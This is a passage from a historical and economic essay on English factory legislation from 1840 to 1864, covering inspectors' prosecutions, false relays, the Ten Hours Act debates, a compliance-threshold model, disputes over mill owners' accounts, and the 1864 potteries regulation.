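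In May 1840 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths again, over a child under 13, and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that the firm had broken the law, but acquitted it because it had not done so wilfully or through gross negligence. They fined the child's father £1 instead.

Fines of this size were so common around Rochdale that people called them the "sovereign remedy", after the gold coin worth £1. The Act allowed fines of up to £20. Some magistrates were stricter about who was responsible. In 1843, magistrates at Bury held a firm's owners answerable for what their overlookers had done, but still fined the firm only £1.

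### What the Act of 1844 changed

A parliamentary committee criticised the Lancashire magistrates after an inquiry that began in 1840, and its recommendations helped shape the Act of 1844. Horner drafted the Act, according to Cawood. It took away the inspectors' powers to try cases and make rules, which had looked the most impressive in 1833, and gave them several new powers that helped them find out what was happening in the mills.

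| Subject | Under the Act of 1833 | Under the Act of 1844 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tried cases | An inspector or one magistrate | Two magistrates, neither of them a factory occupier or an occupier's father, son or brother |
| Who made binding rules | The inspectors | The Secretary of State |
| Deputies | No right of entry | Right to enter mills and factory schools |
| Certifying surgeons | Inspectors chose them without clear authority | Inspectors had legal power to appoint them |
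| Time allowed for a complaint | 14 days | Two months |
| Mealtimes for young persons | Could differ from worker to worker | The same for all young persons and women |

Owners also had to keep a register of the children and young persons they employed, let the inspector take extracts from it, and notify him when they opened a factory. They had to post working hours and mealtimes where everybody could read them, and set those hours by a public clock the inspector had approved. Parliament raised the fines as well.

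Even after the ban on mill-owning magistrates, employers on the Manchester circuit were still dismissing Horner's complaints in the late 1840s, often without giving a reason, according to Hutchins and Harrison. The Act also left unchanged the period within which protected persons could work, from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night. A young person could lawfully work 12 of those 15 hours, and from May 1848 only ten, and the reduction made evasion easier.

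### True and false relays

"Relay" first meant a second set of children. Under the 1833 Act, three children working eight hours each could do the work of two young persons working twelve. But an eight-hour day was hard to combine with school, because ordinary schools taught from nine to twelve and from two until four or five. Horner preferred two sets of half-timers, one working before dinner and the other after. The Act of 1844 adopted this plan, which historians call the true relay.

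In a false relay, the owner kept the same people at the mill all day instead of replacing one group with another, and sent them out at different times so that the machinery ran longer than any of them could lawfully work. The timetable below is a constructed example for 1849. The mill opens at 6 a.m. and closes at 7.30 p.m., and everybody stops for breakfast from 8 to 8.30 and dinner from 12 to 1, which leaves 12 hours of running time.

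| Worker | 6–8 | 8.30–10.30 | 10.30–12 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7.30 | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True relay** | | | | | | | |
| Morning child | Work | Work | Work | School | School | Free | 5½ |
| Afternoon child | Free | School | School | Work | Work | Work | 6½ |
| **False relay** | | | | | | | |
| Ann, 20 | Work | Out | Work | Work | Work | Work | 10 |
| Ben, 15 | Work | Work | Work | Out | Work | Work | 10 |
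| Clara, 17 | Work | Work | Work | Work | Out | Work | 10 |

Suppose an inspector arrives at four o'clock and finds Ann and Ben at work and Clara missing, as the timetable says. If Ann also worked through the morning, she will have done 12 hours by closing time, but the room looks the same either way. To catch the owner, the inspector would have to know Ann by sight and watch her all day, or persuade her to testify against her employer. He could not do this for several hundred workers on different timetables. A child assigned only to the afternoon is much easier to check, because her presence at ten in the morning shows that something is wrong.

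By contrast, anyone passing a mill could see when it was running. Horner told the committee in 1840 that rival manufacturers watched for night work but could not see whether a neighbour overworked his children, since "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". He thought about nine-tenths of mills obeyed the 12-hour limit for young persons, but he was much less confident about the younger children. Most mills that employed them had no second set of children to relieve the first, and the owners told him they managed without children for the remaining four hours of the working day.

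The false relay was also hard on workers who did get their lawful hours off. In the timetable, Ann's ten hours of work are spread over thirteen and a half hours. A correspondent at Stalybridge wrote to Lord Ashley in 1850 about a factory that worked 335 women and young persons in this way. The managers sent them out for half an hour or an hour at a time, in any weather, and some lived two miles away, too far to go home.

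### Ryder v Mills and the fixed working day

Horner had hoped that section 26 of the 1844 Act would end false relays. It counted the hours of all protected persons from the time when the first child or young person began work in the morning. The inspectors took this to mean that the hours then ran on without a break except for meals. In a mill that started at six, all protected persons would therefore have to leave at half past five, after ten hours of work and an hour and a half of meals. Some owners accepted that the count started at six but denied that the hours had to be continuous.

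The dispute became serious after the ten-hour limit came in. The government's lawyers agreed with the inspectors, but many magistrates refused to convict. In August 1848 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, advised the inspectors not to prosecute over relays unless they had reason to believe somebody was working more hours in total than the law allowed. The inspectors in England replied that he had no power to suspend the law and continued to prosecute. James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, sided with Grey. Cawood portrays Stuart as preferring quiet warnings to prosecutions and lobbying ministers to reduce the penalties his colleagues had won.

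The law was now applied differently from place to place. Magistrates in the east and south of England generally supported the inspectors, but in Horner's district 114 mills were working relays in 1849. After one bench had dismissed the same case three times, Horner gave up hope of stopping relays in its area. Owners who obeyed the law accused him of tolerating relays and said they could not compete with mills that ran longer. They had accepted the shorter day on the understanding that it would bind every mill.

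Horner took a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, to the Court of Exchequer, where Baron Parke ruled for the mill in 1850. The judges "strongly conjectured" that Parliament had meant to forbid relays, but found the Act's wording not strict enough to do so. False relays were therefore lawful unless Parliament passed a new Act.

Ashley introduced a bill in March 1850, but the lawyers who examined it concluded that no single clause would work. The government proposed the simpler remedy of making the permitted period almost as long as the working day. Women and young persons could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 and 7, with an hour and a half for meals, and had to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. They therefore worked ten and a half hours on a weekday, and two hours more over the week than under the ten-hour limit. Some campaigners called Ashley a traitor for accepting the proposal.

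In exchange, the rule became much easier to enforce. If an inspector found a woman at her machine at half past six in the evening in a mill that opened at six, her employer was breaking the law, regardless of when she had rested. The fixed day made relays useless as a way to evade inspectors. The manager of one of Manchester's largest mills had told Horner that with relays "if there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all".

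The Act of 1850 left out children under 13. Ashley tried twice to include them and lost, the second time by one vote, after opponents argued that he was really trying to shorten the men's day. Owners soon used the gap, and in 1850 the inspectors counted 257 mills where 3,742 children stayed to help the men after the women and young persons had gone home. The workers' committees asked Parliament to make mills stop their engines at fixed hours, and J. M. Cobbett, the member for Oldham, introduced a bill to do so in 1853. The government would not regulate grown men so openly. Lord Palmerston, by then Home Secretary, instead put children within the same 6-to-6 limits as women and young persons, and from then on no protected person could work in the evening.

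Some owners responded by starting a few minutes early, finishing a few minutes late and trimming both ends of each meal break, which the inspectors called "nibbling". Lookouts warned of an inspector's approach, and the mill stopped its engine before he could see anybody working. The inspectors estimated that nibbling could gain a mill an extra month's work a year. That is about 50 minutes a day, or eight or nine minutes at each of the six points where Horner said it took place. This was much less than the two or three hours a day that owners had gained from relays.

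### How historians judge the prosecutions

The prosecution records have not settled whether the inspectors succeeded. The title of a 1984 article by the historian A. E. Peacock called the prosecutions of 1833 to 1855 successful. Bartrip (1985) questioned that verdict in *Success or failure?*. In the same volume, Nardinelli (1985) suggested an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*, and Peacock (1985) asked in *Factory Act Prosecutions* whether the disputants had a hidden consensus. The records are especially disputed on how far magistrates favoured the owners. Ertürk cites Nardinelli to support the view that magistrates were seldom impartial.

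Even the conviction rate depends on whether one counts employers or charges. One page in the National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* lists six employers whom the inspectors summoned in 1862, a decade after the relay dispute. Magistrates fined five of them between £1 and £3, and in four of those cases the costs were at least as large as the fine. The conviction rate by employer is therefore 83 per cent. But the six had between them overworked or wrongly employed 22 people. If each person counts as a separate charge, the rate is only 23 per cent, although no employer was acquitted, because the inspectors withdrew the other 17 charges, usually once the employer had paid the costs.

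Inspectors also chose which cases to bring, so a high conviction rate might mean that magistrates were fair or that inspectors avoided the benches where they expected to lose. A low rate might reflect magistrates' bias or their reading of the Act. In June 1849 Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. If most of these were relay cases, as the date suggests, the magistrates were reading the Act as the Court of Exchequer did a few months later.

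Behaviour outside court may be better evidence. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in the late 1830s that the weekly wage of children old enough to work the full day had risen from 2s 2d to 4s 8d. Employers would have had little reason to pay more for older children if they had all been ignoring the age limit. Owners also took the inspectors seriously enough to organise against them. In 1855, after a dispute about fencing dangerous machinery, they formed an association with Henry Ashworth as president and asked the government to dismiss Horner. The government reprimanded him for provoking them but kept him in his post.

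The evidence suggests that enforcement worked fairly well where outsiders could see an offence and badly otherwise. By 1840 most mills kept to the 12-hour day for young persons, but the limit on children's hours was followed less consistently. The ten-hour limit failed in many Lancashire mills until Parliament turned it into a limit on the times of day when the workers it protected could be employed.

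### Ertürk's compliance threshold

Fines of £1 do not easily explain why most owners eventually obeyed. Ertürk's explanation is that an owner's decision depended on how many others were already obeying. He extends the two-mill game to a whole trade of identical mills. The same invented profits can be used for the two extremes, where either none or all of the other mills obey.

Let *x* be the share of firms that comply, and assume that profits change linearly with *x*. A firm that complies then earns 2 + 6*x*, which rises from 2 to 8, and a firm that defies the law earns 5 + 5*x*, which rises from 5 to 10. Defying the law earns a firm 3 − *x* more, which is always at least 2, so no firm complies without a penalty.

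Suppose a firm that defies the limit can expect to lose 2.5 in penalties. Defying then yields 2.5 + 5*x*, where *x* is the share of firms that comply, and complying is better once *x* exceeds one half. If 40 per cent of firms comply, complying yields 4.4 and defying 4.5, so firms gradually switch to defying until none comply. If 60 per cent comply, complying yields 5.6 and defying 5.5, so firms switch to complying until all do. The same law and penalty can therefore lead to full compliance or none, depending on how many firms comply at the start.

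This version subtracts the same penalty at every level of compliance, which is simpler than Ertürk's approach. In his diagram the penalty is zero when everybody defies the law and reaches its full size only when everybody else complies. This might make sense if inspectors can concentrate on a single offender but not on a whole trade. With this rising penalty, the payoff from defying is 5 + 2.5*x*, and the threshold rises to about 86 per cent.

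| Share of firms complying | Complying pays | Defying pays, no penalty | Defying pays, fixed penalty of 2.5 | Defying pays, penalty rising to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 5.63 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 8.75 | 6.25 | 6.88 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 9.5 | 7 | 7.25 |
| All | 8 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The two versions differ in how compliance starts. A fixed penalty above 3 makes even the first firm comply, as in the two-mill game. With a rising penalty, a bigger fine lowers the threshold but never makes the first firm comply, because at that point it faces no penalty. A core of firms must first comply for some other reason. In the cotton trade, that core could have been the owners who already worked shorter hours, such as those who asked for inspectors in 1833.

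Ertürk argues that organised workers then lowered the threshold. The state alone was too weak to frighten many owners, but an owner who broke the law also risked retaliation from his workers. Ertürk thinks this threat was credible enough to let owners commit to a restraint that served their shared interest. In the fixed-penalty version, raising the expected penalty from 2.5 to 2.8 cuts the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent. Good relations with workers could also lower the threshold by making compliance more profitable. With the penalty still at 2.5, adding 0.3 to the profit from complying also cuts it to 20 per cent.

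Workers had to solve the same kind of problem before they could threaten anyone. The first to join a union bears the greatest risk, and joining is worthwhile only when enough others have joined. Ertürk suggests that even a badly enforced Act helped by giving workers a common demand to organise around.

His evidence comes mainly from Marx and later historians, and he does not compare obedience in strongly and weakly organised towns. Marx observed that the shorter day took hold first in large modern industries, where workers were better organised. But those industries also came under the law first, and their owners could adjust more easily. The timing of the relay dispute gives his argument some support. Marx thought that the crushing of the Paris rising in June 1848 united the propertied classes in England against the workers, and false relays spread in the following months. Hutchins and Harrison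 link the spread of relays to the recovery of trade in 1849, which made longer hours profitable again.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. The Short Time Committees in Lancashire had reorganised by 1849, yet relays kept spreading. The committees responded by campaigning for a new law, and the sources record no wave of strikes against the mills that used relays. Many spinners had also profited from overworking the children they employed. Workers did help Horner, and Cawood found that they supported him far more willingly than manufacturers did. But owners who obeyed the law had their own reasons to watch their rivals and complain about them.

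Organised workers probably raised the expected penalty most by getting the law changed. Suppose the fine is 10 and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of proving an offence when a mill uses a false relay. The expected penalty is 1, which is too low for anybody to comply in either version of the model. If a fixed closing time raises the chance to one in three, the expected penalty rises to 3.3 without a larger fine or more inspectors.

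## The Ten Hours Act of 1847

The House of Commons backed the ten-hour limit in March 1844, rejected it that May and again in 1846, and passed it in 1847. The limit legally covered only women and young persons under 18, but hardly anyone in Parliament believed it would affect only them. Lancashire owners later tried to evade it with relays.

### Why the limit would reach men

By 1844 the campaigners' proposals covered every worker except adult men. A mill could not easily run without women and young persons, so limiting their day to ten hours would in practice shorten the men's day too.

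Members on both sides said the bill was meant to limit adults' working hours. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Henry Labouchere, a minister who opposed the bill, told the Commons in May 1847 that its object was to stop adults working more than ten hours a day in factories. He said that the bill's wording did not reveal this, but that its supporters did not deny it. One of them, Bernal, had conceded the point in February.

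The indirect route suited members who thought grown men should bargain for themselves. Lord John Russell, the Whig leader, argued in 1844 that the proposal would not stop men from working twelve or fourteen hours if they were willing to. This was legally true, and owners later relied on it when they used relays to keep the men's machines running.

### From Ashley's amendment to Fielden's bill

In 1844 Sir James Graham, Home Secretary in Sir Robert Peel's Conservative government, proposed to keep the 12-hour day for young persons and extend it to women. Lord Ashley, who led the ten-hours campaign in the Commons, tried to shorten the day by changing the bill's definition of night, when protected persons could not work. Night began at eight in the evening under Graham's bill, and Ashley wanted it to begin at six. According to Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories*, he also wanted two hours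 for meals, which would leave ten hours of work between six in the morning and six in the evening. The Commons sided with him on 18 March. Graham admitted that members had in effect adopted a ten-hours bill, according to Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories Adjourned*.

Four days later, members had to set the number of hours in another clause. They rejected twelve and then ten, in two votes that The Spectator's *Postscript* reported the next day. In each vote 369 members took part, so if they were the same members, at least five voted against both limits. Graham withdrew the bill and brought in another, which left the 12-hour limit of 1833 in place.

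In May, Ashley tried to add a clause setting an eleven-hour day from October 1844 and a ten-hour day from October 1847. Peel told the House that he would retire to private life if it voted against him. He argued that members had a duty to refuse a popular measure if they believed it would hurt the people who wanted it. According to Hansard, Russell replied that the threat had made argument useless, because members who agreed with Ashley would now vote against him to keep the government in office. The House rejected the clause by a large majority. The Spectator's *News of the Week* described the Commons as reversing its decision with "Ministers commanding", but saw little reason for indignation.

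Ashley introduced another bill in 1846 but then gave up his seat. He represented an agricultural county and could no longer support the Corn Laws, the taxes on imported grain that protected British farmers and landowners. John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and Radical member for Oldham, took over the bill and lost by ten votes. Within weeks Parliament repealed the Corn Laws and Peel's government fell. Russell became prime minister with a cabinet divided over the ten-hour day, and he let his ministers vote as they wished.

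Fielden tried again in January 1847. His bill set an eleven-hour day at first and a ten-hour day from May 1848, with eight hours on Saturdays, which made a week of 58 hours.

| Date | Question before the Commons | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 1844 | Should night begin at eight? | 170 | 179 |
| 18 March 1844 | Should it begin at six? | 161 | 153 |
| 22 March 1844 | A twelve-hour day | 183 | 186 |
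| 22 March 1844 | A ten-hour day | 181 | 188 |
| May 1846 | Second reading, the vote on the principle of the ten-hours bill | 193 | 203 |
| February 1847 | Second reading of Fielden's new bill | 195 | 87 |
| Spring 1847 | Ten hours instead of eleven | 144 | 66 |
| 3 May 1847 | Third reading, the final vote | 151 | 88 |

Russell and Benjamin Disraeli voted for the bill at the end, and Peel and Graham voted against it.

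### Who wanted ten hours

Mill workers gave the ten-hours bill mass support. In 1846 they and their allies sent Parliament more petitions for it than Parliament received for repeal of the Corn Laws. Opponents warned that shorter hours would mean lower pay. A woollen manufacturer told the Commons that 650,000 factory workers earned £12 million a year and would lose £2 million of it. That comes to about 1s 2d a week out of an average wage of 7s 1d. Twenty-one meetings in northern textile towns passed resolutions in favour of ten hours even if wages fell to match. The member for Rochdale put the question to a meeting there, and then separately to the women in the hall, and both groups told him to support the bill. According to Hansard, he admitted that a different opinion prevailed among the town's voters. Most mill workers could not vote, so they needed the support of people who could.

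Many of these allies were Tories with religious motives. Ashley was an evangelical Anglican who wanted workers to have time for worship, schooling and family life. The Peel Web, a history website, lists an Anglican parson, a Tory Methodist and several Liberal manufacturers among the campaign's leaders. It also notes that many bishops came to the House of Lords to support the bill. Russell's reasons were partly political. He feared that a crowded factory population without leisure or education would turn against the country's institutions and follow "the wildest demagogues".

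Landowners stood to lose little by voting for shorter hours in the mills, and many of them resented the manufacturers campaigning against the Corn Laws. An opponent of the ten-hour day, whose speech The Spectator summarised in May 1844, blamed the March majorities on hatred of manufacturers and a wish to embarrass the government.

Only a minority of mill owners joined the coalition, and by May 1844, 360 masters had petitioned against a ten-hour day. One supporter was Fielden. John Bright, a mill owner who opposed the bill, called Fielden's firm the greatest cotton concern in England. Another supporter, Charles Hindley, told the Commons that everything he had in the world depended on manufacturing property. He had no hope that manufacturers would shorten hours themselves, and he thought workers would never be united enough to refuse the extra hours.

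Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, trace the split between owners largely to their supply of labour. Fielden's mills were around Todmorden, and William Kenworthy, another supporter, did business in Blackburn. In both districts power looms had put handloom weavers out of work, and owners feared riots and attacks on machinery. Fielden turned away scores of weavers every week and argued that a shorter day would create jobs for them. Robert Hyde Greg and the Ashworth brothers, who led the opposition, had too few workers. The Ashworths' mills stood idle in 1834 and 1835 for lack of workers, so they could not easily have hired more people to make up for lost hours.

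Fielden also thought that shorter hours throughout the trade would relieve the pressure on the price of raw cotton. He wanted a law so that competitors could not undercut owners who shortened their hours. He therefore saw long hours as a collective-action problem, whereas most of the 360 petitioners presumably expected to lose from a common rule.

Toms and Shepherd write that Fielden's mills had a long tradition of ten-hour days. But in his own pamphlet, *The Curse of the Factory System* (1836), Fielden recalled that the family's works ran no more than ten hours a day for several years after he started there as a boy, which implies that the day later grew longer. If so, he had followed his competitors to longer hours and wanted Parliament to release him from that pressure.

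Some of his opponents could act together when it suited them. Sir A. L. Hay, who spoke against the bill in February 1847, read out a letter from Scotland in which mill owners unanimously threatened to answer a ten-hours law by cutting the day to eight hours and wages by a third.

### Why 1847?

Between the second readings of 1846 and 1847, support for the ten-hours bill grew by two votes, while opposition fell by 116, from 203 to 87. Any explanation of why the bill passed when it did has to account mainly for the drop in opposing votes.

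The usual political explanation is that landowners took revenge for the repeal of the Corn Laws. Repeal had split the Conservatives into Protectionists, who defended the grain taxes, and Peelites, who followed Peel. A Whig member made this charge in 1847, and the voting lends it some support. The London *Standard* counted 51 Protectionists who had helped Peel defeat the bill in 1846, and only four of them voted against it at the second reading in 1847. Most of the others seem to have stayed away. They no longer owed Peel any loyalty, and a warning that the bill would ruin northern mill owners was unlikely to bring them back to vote against it.

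Revenge for repeal cannot explain the majorities of March 1844, however, which came two years earlier. Nor can it explain the 117 Protectionists who already supported the bill in May 1846, although the quarrel over the Corn Laws had begun by then and may have influenced some of them. The bill would also have passed, by 195 to 134, even if all 47 missing Protectionists had returned to vote against it. Most of the other missing opponents must have been Peelites and Whigs, who had no reason to avenge the Corn Laws.

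The trade depression could have influenced members of every party. By early 1847 many mills were working less than ten hours a day because they could not sell more cloth, and a ten-hour limit would cost them nothing until trade recovered. Bernal claimed that every mill in the kingdom was on short time, and he blamed the steam engine for overstocking the world's markets. Another supporter said adults in the factories had worked less than ten hours a day on average since 1837, but he did not show how he calculated this.

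Owners' later behaviour fits this explanation, since relays spread after trade revived in 1849 and longer hours became profitable again. But a depression did not always help the campaign. Trade was also very bad in 1842, when Peel's government said it opposed a ten-hours bill. Opponents in 1847 knew that the law would outlast the slump. One of them therefore moved to limit the law to three years, but then withdrew the motion.

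The change of government probably mattered most to whether the bill passed, and neither explanation gives it enough weight. In 1844 a majority supported shorter hours until Peel threatened to resign. In 1846, with Peel still in office, the bill lost by ten votes. Of the members who had voted for ten hours in 1844, nine voted against it and 46 did not vote. By 1847 the prime minister supported the bill and nobody's office depended on defeating it. The depression and the Conservative split help to explain why it passed so easily.

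### Senior's last hour

Opponents were still quoting Nassau Senior's *Letters* of 1837 in the debates of 1847. In his imaginary mill, the last hour of the working day brought in £10,000 a year in sales and so earned the whole net profit.

Senior mistakenly subtracts those sales without reducing the costs. A shorter day uses less cotton and, in a mill that pays by the piece, lowers the wage bill. If an owner cuts the day by a share *c*, his profit falls by *c* × (*S* − *V*), where *S* is his yearly sales and *V* is the part of his yearly costs that falls with output. Senior's answer is correct only if *V* is zero. Toms and Shepherd likewise say that his claim requires all costs to be fixed.

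With Senior's £20,000 of cotton and wages as *V*, about £1,700 of the profit remains, but the calculation still charges the whole £80,000 of building and machinery against one year's sales. It also counts the £20,000 only once, although an owner gets that money back when he sells his yarn and then spends it again. If he spends it five times a year (an invented figure that leaves Senior's sales and profit unchanged), cotton and wages cost £100,000 a year, and the only fixed cost is Senior's £5,000 for wear.

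| £ a year | Senior, 11½ hours | Senior, 10½ hours | Corrected, 11½ hours | Corrected, 10½ hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 115,000 | 105,000 | 115,000 | 105,000 |
| Cotton and wages | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 91,304 |
| Building and machinery | 80,000 | 80,000 | – | – |
| Wear | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Net profit | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 8,696 |

The last hour now earns £1,304. Giving it up shortens the working day by about 9 per cent but reduces the owner's profit by 13 per cent, because wear costs him the same as before. Opponents of the bill were therefore right that profits would fall by a larger percentage than hours if prices and hourly output stayed the same.

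These fixed costs depend on how long the machines run, which can differ from how long each person works. Richard Monckton Milnes, who supported Ashley, told the Commons in 1844 that a large firm believed it could pay as much for eight hours' work as it then paid for twelve if it ran its machines for sixteen hours with two sets of workers.

### Whose accounts?

The profit a mill would lose under a shorter day depended on its fixed costs, and in 1833 Parliament had heard about these almost entirely from owners who opposed the change. Greg told the Royal Commission that his mill at Quarry Bank spent £13,401 a year, excluding raw cotton, to spin 880,000 pounds of yarn. Under a ten-hours law, he said, output would fall by 17 per cent, to 727,000 pounds, but costs by only 5 per cent, to £12,730. These figures imply that about 71 per cent of his costs were fixed, so he must have been counting a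 large part of the wages as fixed.

Toms and Shepherd checked such evidence against the owners' private ledgers. Greg told the commission that he charged for depreciation, the yearly loss in value of his buildings and machines, but Toms and Shepherd found no such charge in his surviving accounts. His costs also included rent and interest that the partners paid to themselves. Edward Tufnell, one of the commissioners, cited an anonymous firm's accounts as proof that profits in the trade were low. The firm's figures for 1829 to 1831 match Greg's ledger exactly. Greg's family also owned a far more profitable mill at Bury, but Tufnell did not use its accounts. Leonard Horner, the factory inspector, warned Senior in 1837 to treat owners' statements about profits with great caution, because "their object always is to show for how little they work".

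The campaigners had boycotted the commission and could not answer these figures at the time, but in the 1840s they had figures from mill owners. In 1842 Kenworthy published a pamphlet estimating that a ten-hour day would make cloth cost a farthing more a yard. Fielden cited it in the Commons in 1844 and asked whether the country was so near ruin that a farthing would seal its fate. Another estimate in the same debates put the increase at 5d on 25 yards of calico, or a fifth of a penny a yard, though the government thought this too low.

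The two sides disagreed mainly about interest and depreciation. Campaigners argued that machines wore out more slowly if they ran for fewer hours, and that a mill using less cotton had less money tied up in stock. Opponents replied that new inventions made machinery out of date however little an owner used it. These assumptions produced very different estimates of the fixed cost in a pound of yarn:

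| Estimate | Pence per pound |
|---|---|
| Owners opposed to a shorter day, average, 1833 | 1.516 |
| Kenworthy, 1842 | 0.300 |
| Ashley, 1844 | 0.293 |
| The Ashworths' private reply to Kenworthy | 3.887 |
| Two comparable mills that Horner examined | 0.763 and 1.254 |
| The Ashworths' ledger, re-sorted by Toms and Shepherd | 1.856 |

Toms and Shepherd's figures do not clearly support their conclusion that the campaigners were closer to the truth. Horner's two mills average about 1d, which is closer to what the opponents claimed in 1833 than to what Kenworthy or Ashley claimed. The Ashworths overstated their fixed costs by a factor of roughly two, but the campaigners' figure is only about a sixth of what the ledger implies. Some of the gap may come from differences in the yarn, since a pound of fine yarn takes longer to spin than a pound of coarse.

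The Ashworths' ledger also shows how both sides could be partly right. Cutting the week from 69 hours to 60 would have reduced output by 13 per cent and raised the fixed cost of each pound of yarn by little more than a farthing. But the firm's yearly profit would have fallen 25 per cent, from £2,712 to £2,032. To recover this loss, the firm would have needed about 0.58d more for each pound of yarn it sold. An owner acting alone could not have raised his price by that much, and even a law that bound every British mill might not have raised it enough if foreign mills made up the lost output or customers bought less. Greg expected customers to buy less, which would explain why he opposed even a rule that bound his competitors.

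Toms and Shepherd doubt that the campaign would have succeeded so quickly without these accounts. The timing is some evidence against this view, because the Commons had already heard the campaigners' figures when it rejected the ten-hour day in May 1844 and again in 1846. In 1844 Russell called the rival estimates contradictory and one of them incomprehensible. The accounts probably did more to reassure members who already favoured a shorter day than to convert those who did not.

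### The trial at Preston

Robert Gardner, a mill owner at Preston, reportedly cut his workers' day from twelve hours to eleven without losing output. In a passage of his May 1845 report that Hay read to the Commons in February 1847, Horner discussed experiments at Preston in which mills produced as much in eleven hours as they had in twelve. The passage confirms that such trials took place, but it gives no figures and names no mill owner, so it doesn't confirm Gardner's part in them.

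Horner did not think the experiments justified a new law. He wrote that in "a very large proportion of the factories" shorter hours would necessarily reduce output and, if wages stayed the same, raise its cost. Toms and Shepherd say that the Preston results influenced him to work with Ashley for the ten-hours bill of 1844. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the record, because a year later he rejected the experiments as grounds for a new law.

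A mill that cuts its day from twelve hours to eleven has to raise its hourly output by 9 per cent to produce as much as before, about the gain Robert Owen had expected at New Lanark. A cut to ten hours requires a gain of 20 per cent. Rested workers might achieve part of this by starting promptly and mending broken threads faster, but they could do little where the machines already ran with few stops. An owner could also speed up his machines. Without a record of machine speeds, nobody can tell whether shorter hours or faster machinery kept up the output at Preston.

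If the result was genuine, some owners could have given up the twelfth hour and lost nothing even if their competitors kept it, so competition did not force every mill to work it. This made the campaigners' case harder to argue, because an owner who loses nothing by shortening the day does not need a law to protect him. A law would still help if most owners did not believe the result or could not afford to test it. The trial did not cover the cut from eleven hours to ten, and the Ashworths' ledger suggests that an owner who made that cut alone would have lost money unless his workers raised their hourly output again.

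## Employers who asked to be regulated: the potteries and other trades, 1860 to 1878

Most cotton masters fought the ten-hour limit, though a minority asked for it. The Staffordshire potteries had no legal limit on hours, and in the early 1860s twenty-six firms there, including Wedgwood and Minton, asked the government for a law.

In August 1861 the Earl of Shaftesbury, formerly Lord Ashley, asked the House of Lords for an inquiry into trades outside the Factory Acts. The Children's Employment Commission followed and sat for about five years. Its first report, in 1863, covered potteries, match-making and several other trades, and printed the potters' memorial (a formal petition).

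### What the potters wrote

About 4,500 children aged eight to twelve worked in the potteries, along with 6,500 young persons. H. A. Bruce, the minister in charge of the bill that followed, described their work to the Commons in 1864, according to Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*. Some turned the jigger, which drove the potter's wheel, and others carried newly moulded ware into drying stoves heated to 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. They worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best masters and 13 or 14 under the worst.

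Marx used the memorial as evidence that competition prevented the firms from limiting children's hours themselves. He quoted its statement that "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" would fail, but ended the quotation before the reason. The reason, which Bruce read out and Hutchins and Harrison also quote, was that "a portion only of the employers could be brought to consent". None of the passages quoted in these three sources mentions competition. The signatories expected other firms to refuse an agreement, whereas in Mill's example people join one and then break it. A firm might refuse because it would lose even if every firm joined, or because it would gain most by staying out while its rivals kept to the limit.

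Marx dated the memorial to the beginning of 1863. Hutchins and Harrison put it "apparently in 1862", which is more likely, because the memorial asked the Home Secretary for a commission to investigate. The magazine Once a Week confirmed in 1863 that 26 of the principal firms had signed. The commission counted 180 earthenware and china factories in North Staffordshire, according to the local history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. If each firm had one factory, about one in seven signed.

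The masters also wanted a law so that they could limit children's hours and blame Parliament for the change. As in many cotton mills, the workmen employed the boys. Many potters drank or idled early in the week and then worked late to catch up, keeping the children with them. A child earned the same for a 16-hour day as for a 12-hour one, so the extra hours cost the workman nothing. The commissioners reported that manufacturers deplored this but dared not stop it, because the men might riot, and losing one group of workers would halt the rest. Masters also wanted power to make rules on cleanliness and ventilation and to punish workmen who broke them, and the 1864 Act allowed penalties of up to £1.

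### A law, but which law?

The government proposed to put the potteries under the Factory Acts, with half-time work and schooling for children from the age of eight. The potteries' representatives in Parliament objected. Viscount Ingestre said the memorial had asked for a ban on work by children under ten, and that manufacturers thought the Factory Acts unsuited to their trade. H. R. Grenfell wanted to apply the rules for mines instead. Alderman Copeland, a pottery manufacturer, proposed banning work before the age of ten and limiting it to seven and a half hours a day after that.

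A minimum age of ten was stricter than the government's plan with respect to the youngest children, but easier on employers with respect to older ones. Half-time work required two sets of children, and many masters doubted they could find enough. The mines law allowed a boy to work full time from the age of ten if a schoolmaster certified that he could read and write. School inspectors told the government that such certificates were often worthless, and one called the law's schooling rules a complete failure in Staffordshire. Copeland's version would have limited hours more than the mines law did, but the manufacturers who had asked for a law were now resisting the version that had worked in textiles.

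They also disputed the evidence. A local physician, J. T. Arlidge, had told the commission that two-thirds or more of the potters had scrofula, a disease of the glands and bones. In a letter that Grenfell read to the Commons, Arlidge explained that he had based the figure mostly on patients at his infirmary and now thought a third was more likely. Bruce had stronger evidence in the death rates. Among men aged 45 to 55, chest diseases killed 1,309 in every 100,000 at Stoke-upon-Trent, against 692 in England and Wales. These deaths were good evidence for removing dust, but weaker evidence of how many hours a child could safely work.

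Parliament passed the government's version in 1864. It covered potteries and the making of matches, percussion caps, cartridges, wallpaper and fustian, a cotton cloth whose pile workers cut by hand. Regulation was most urgent in the match trade. Phosphorus fumes could destroy a worker's jaw, and an inspector found only 14 of 48 match works tolerably safe, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 24 July 1863 vol 172 cc1331-8*. The Act banned women, young persons and children from eating in rooms where certain dangerous processes took place. Bruce had also planned to cover about 2,300 workers who finished and folded cloth, but he dropped them after employers in Bradford, Belfast, Dundee and Leeds objected.

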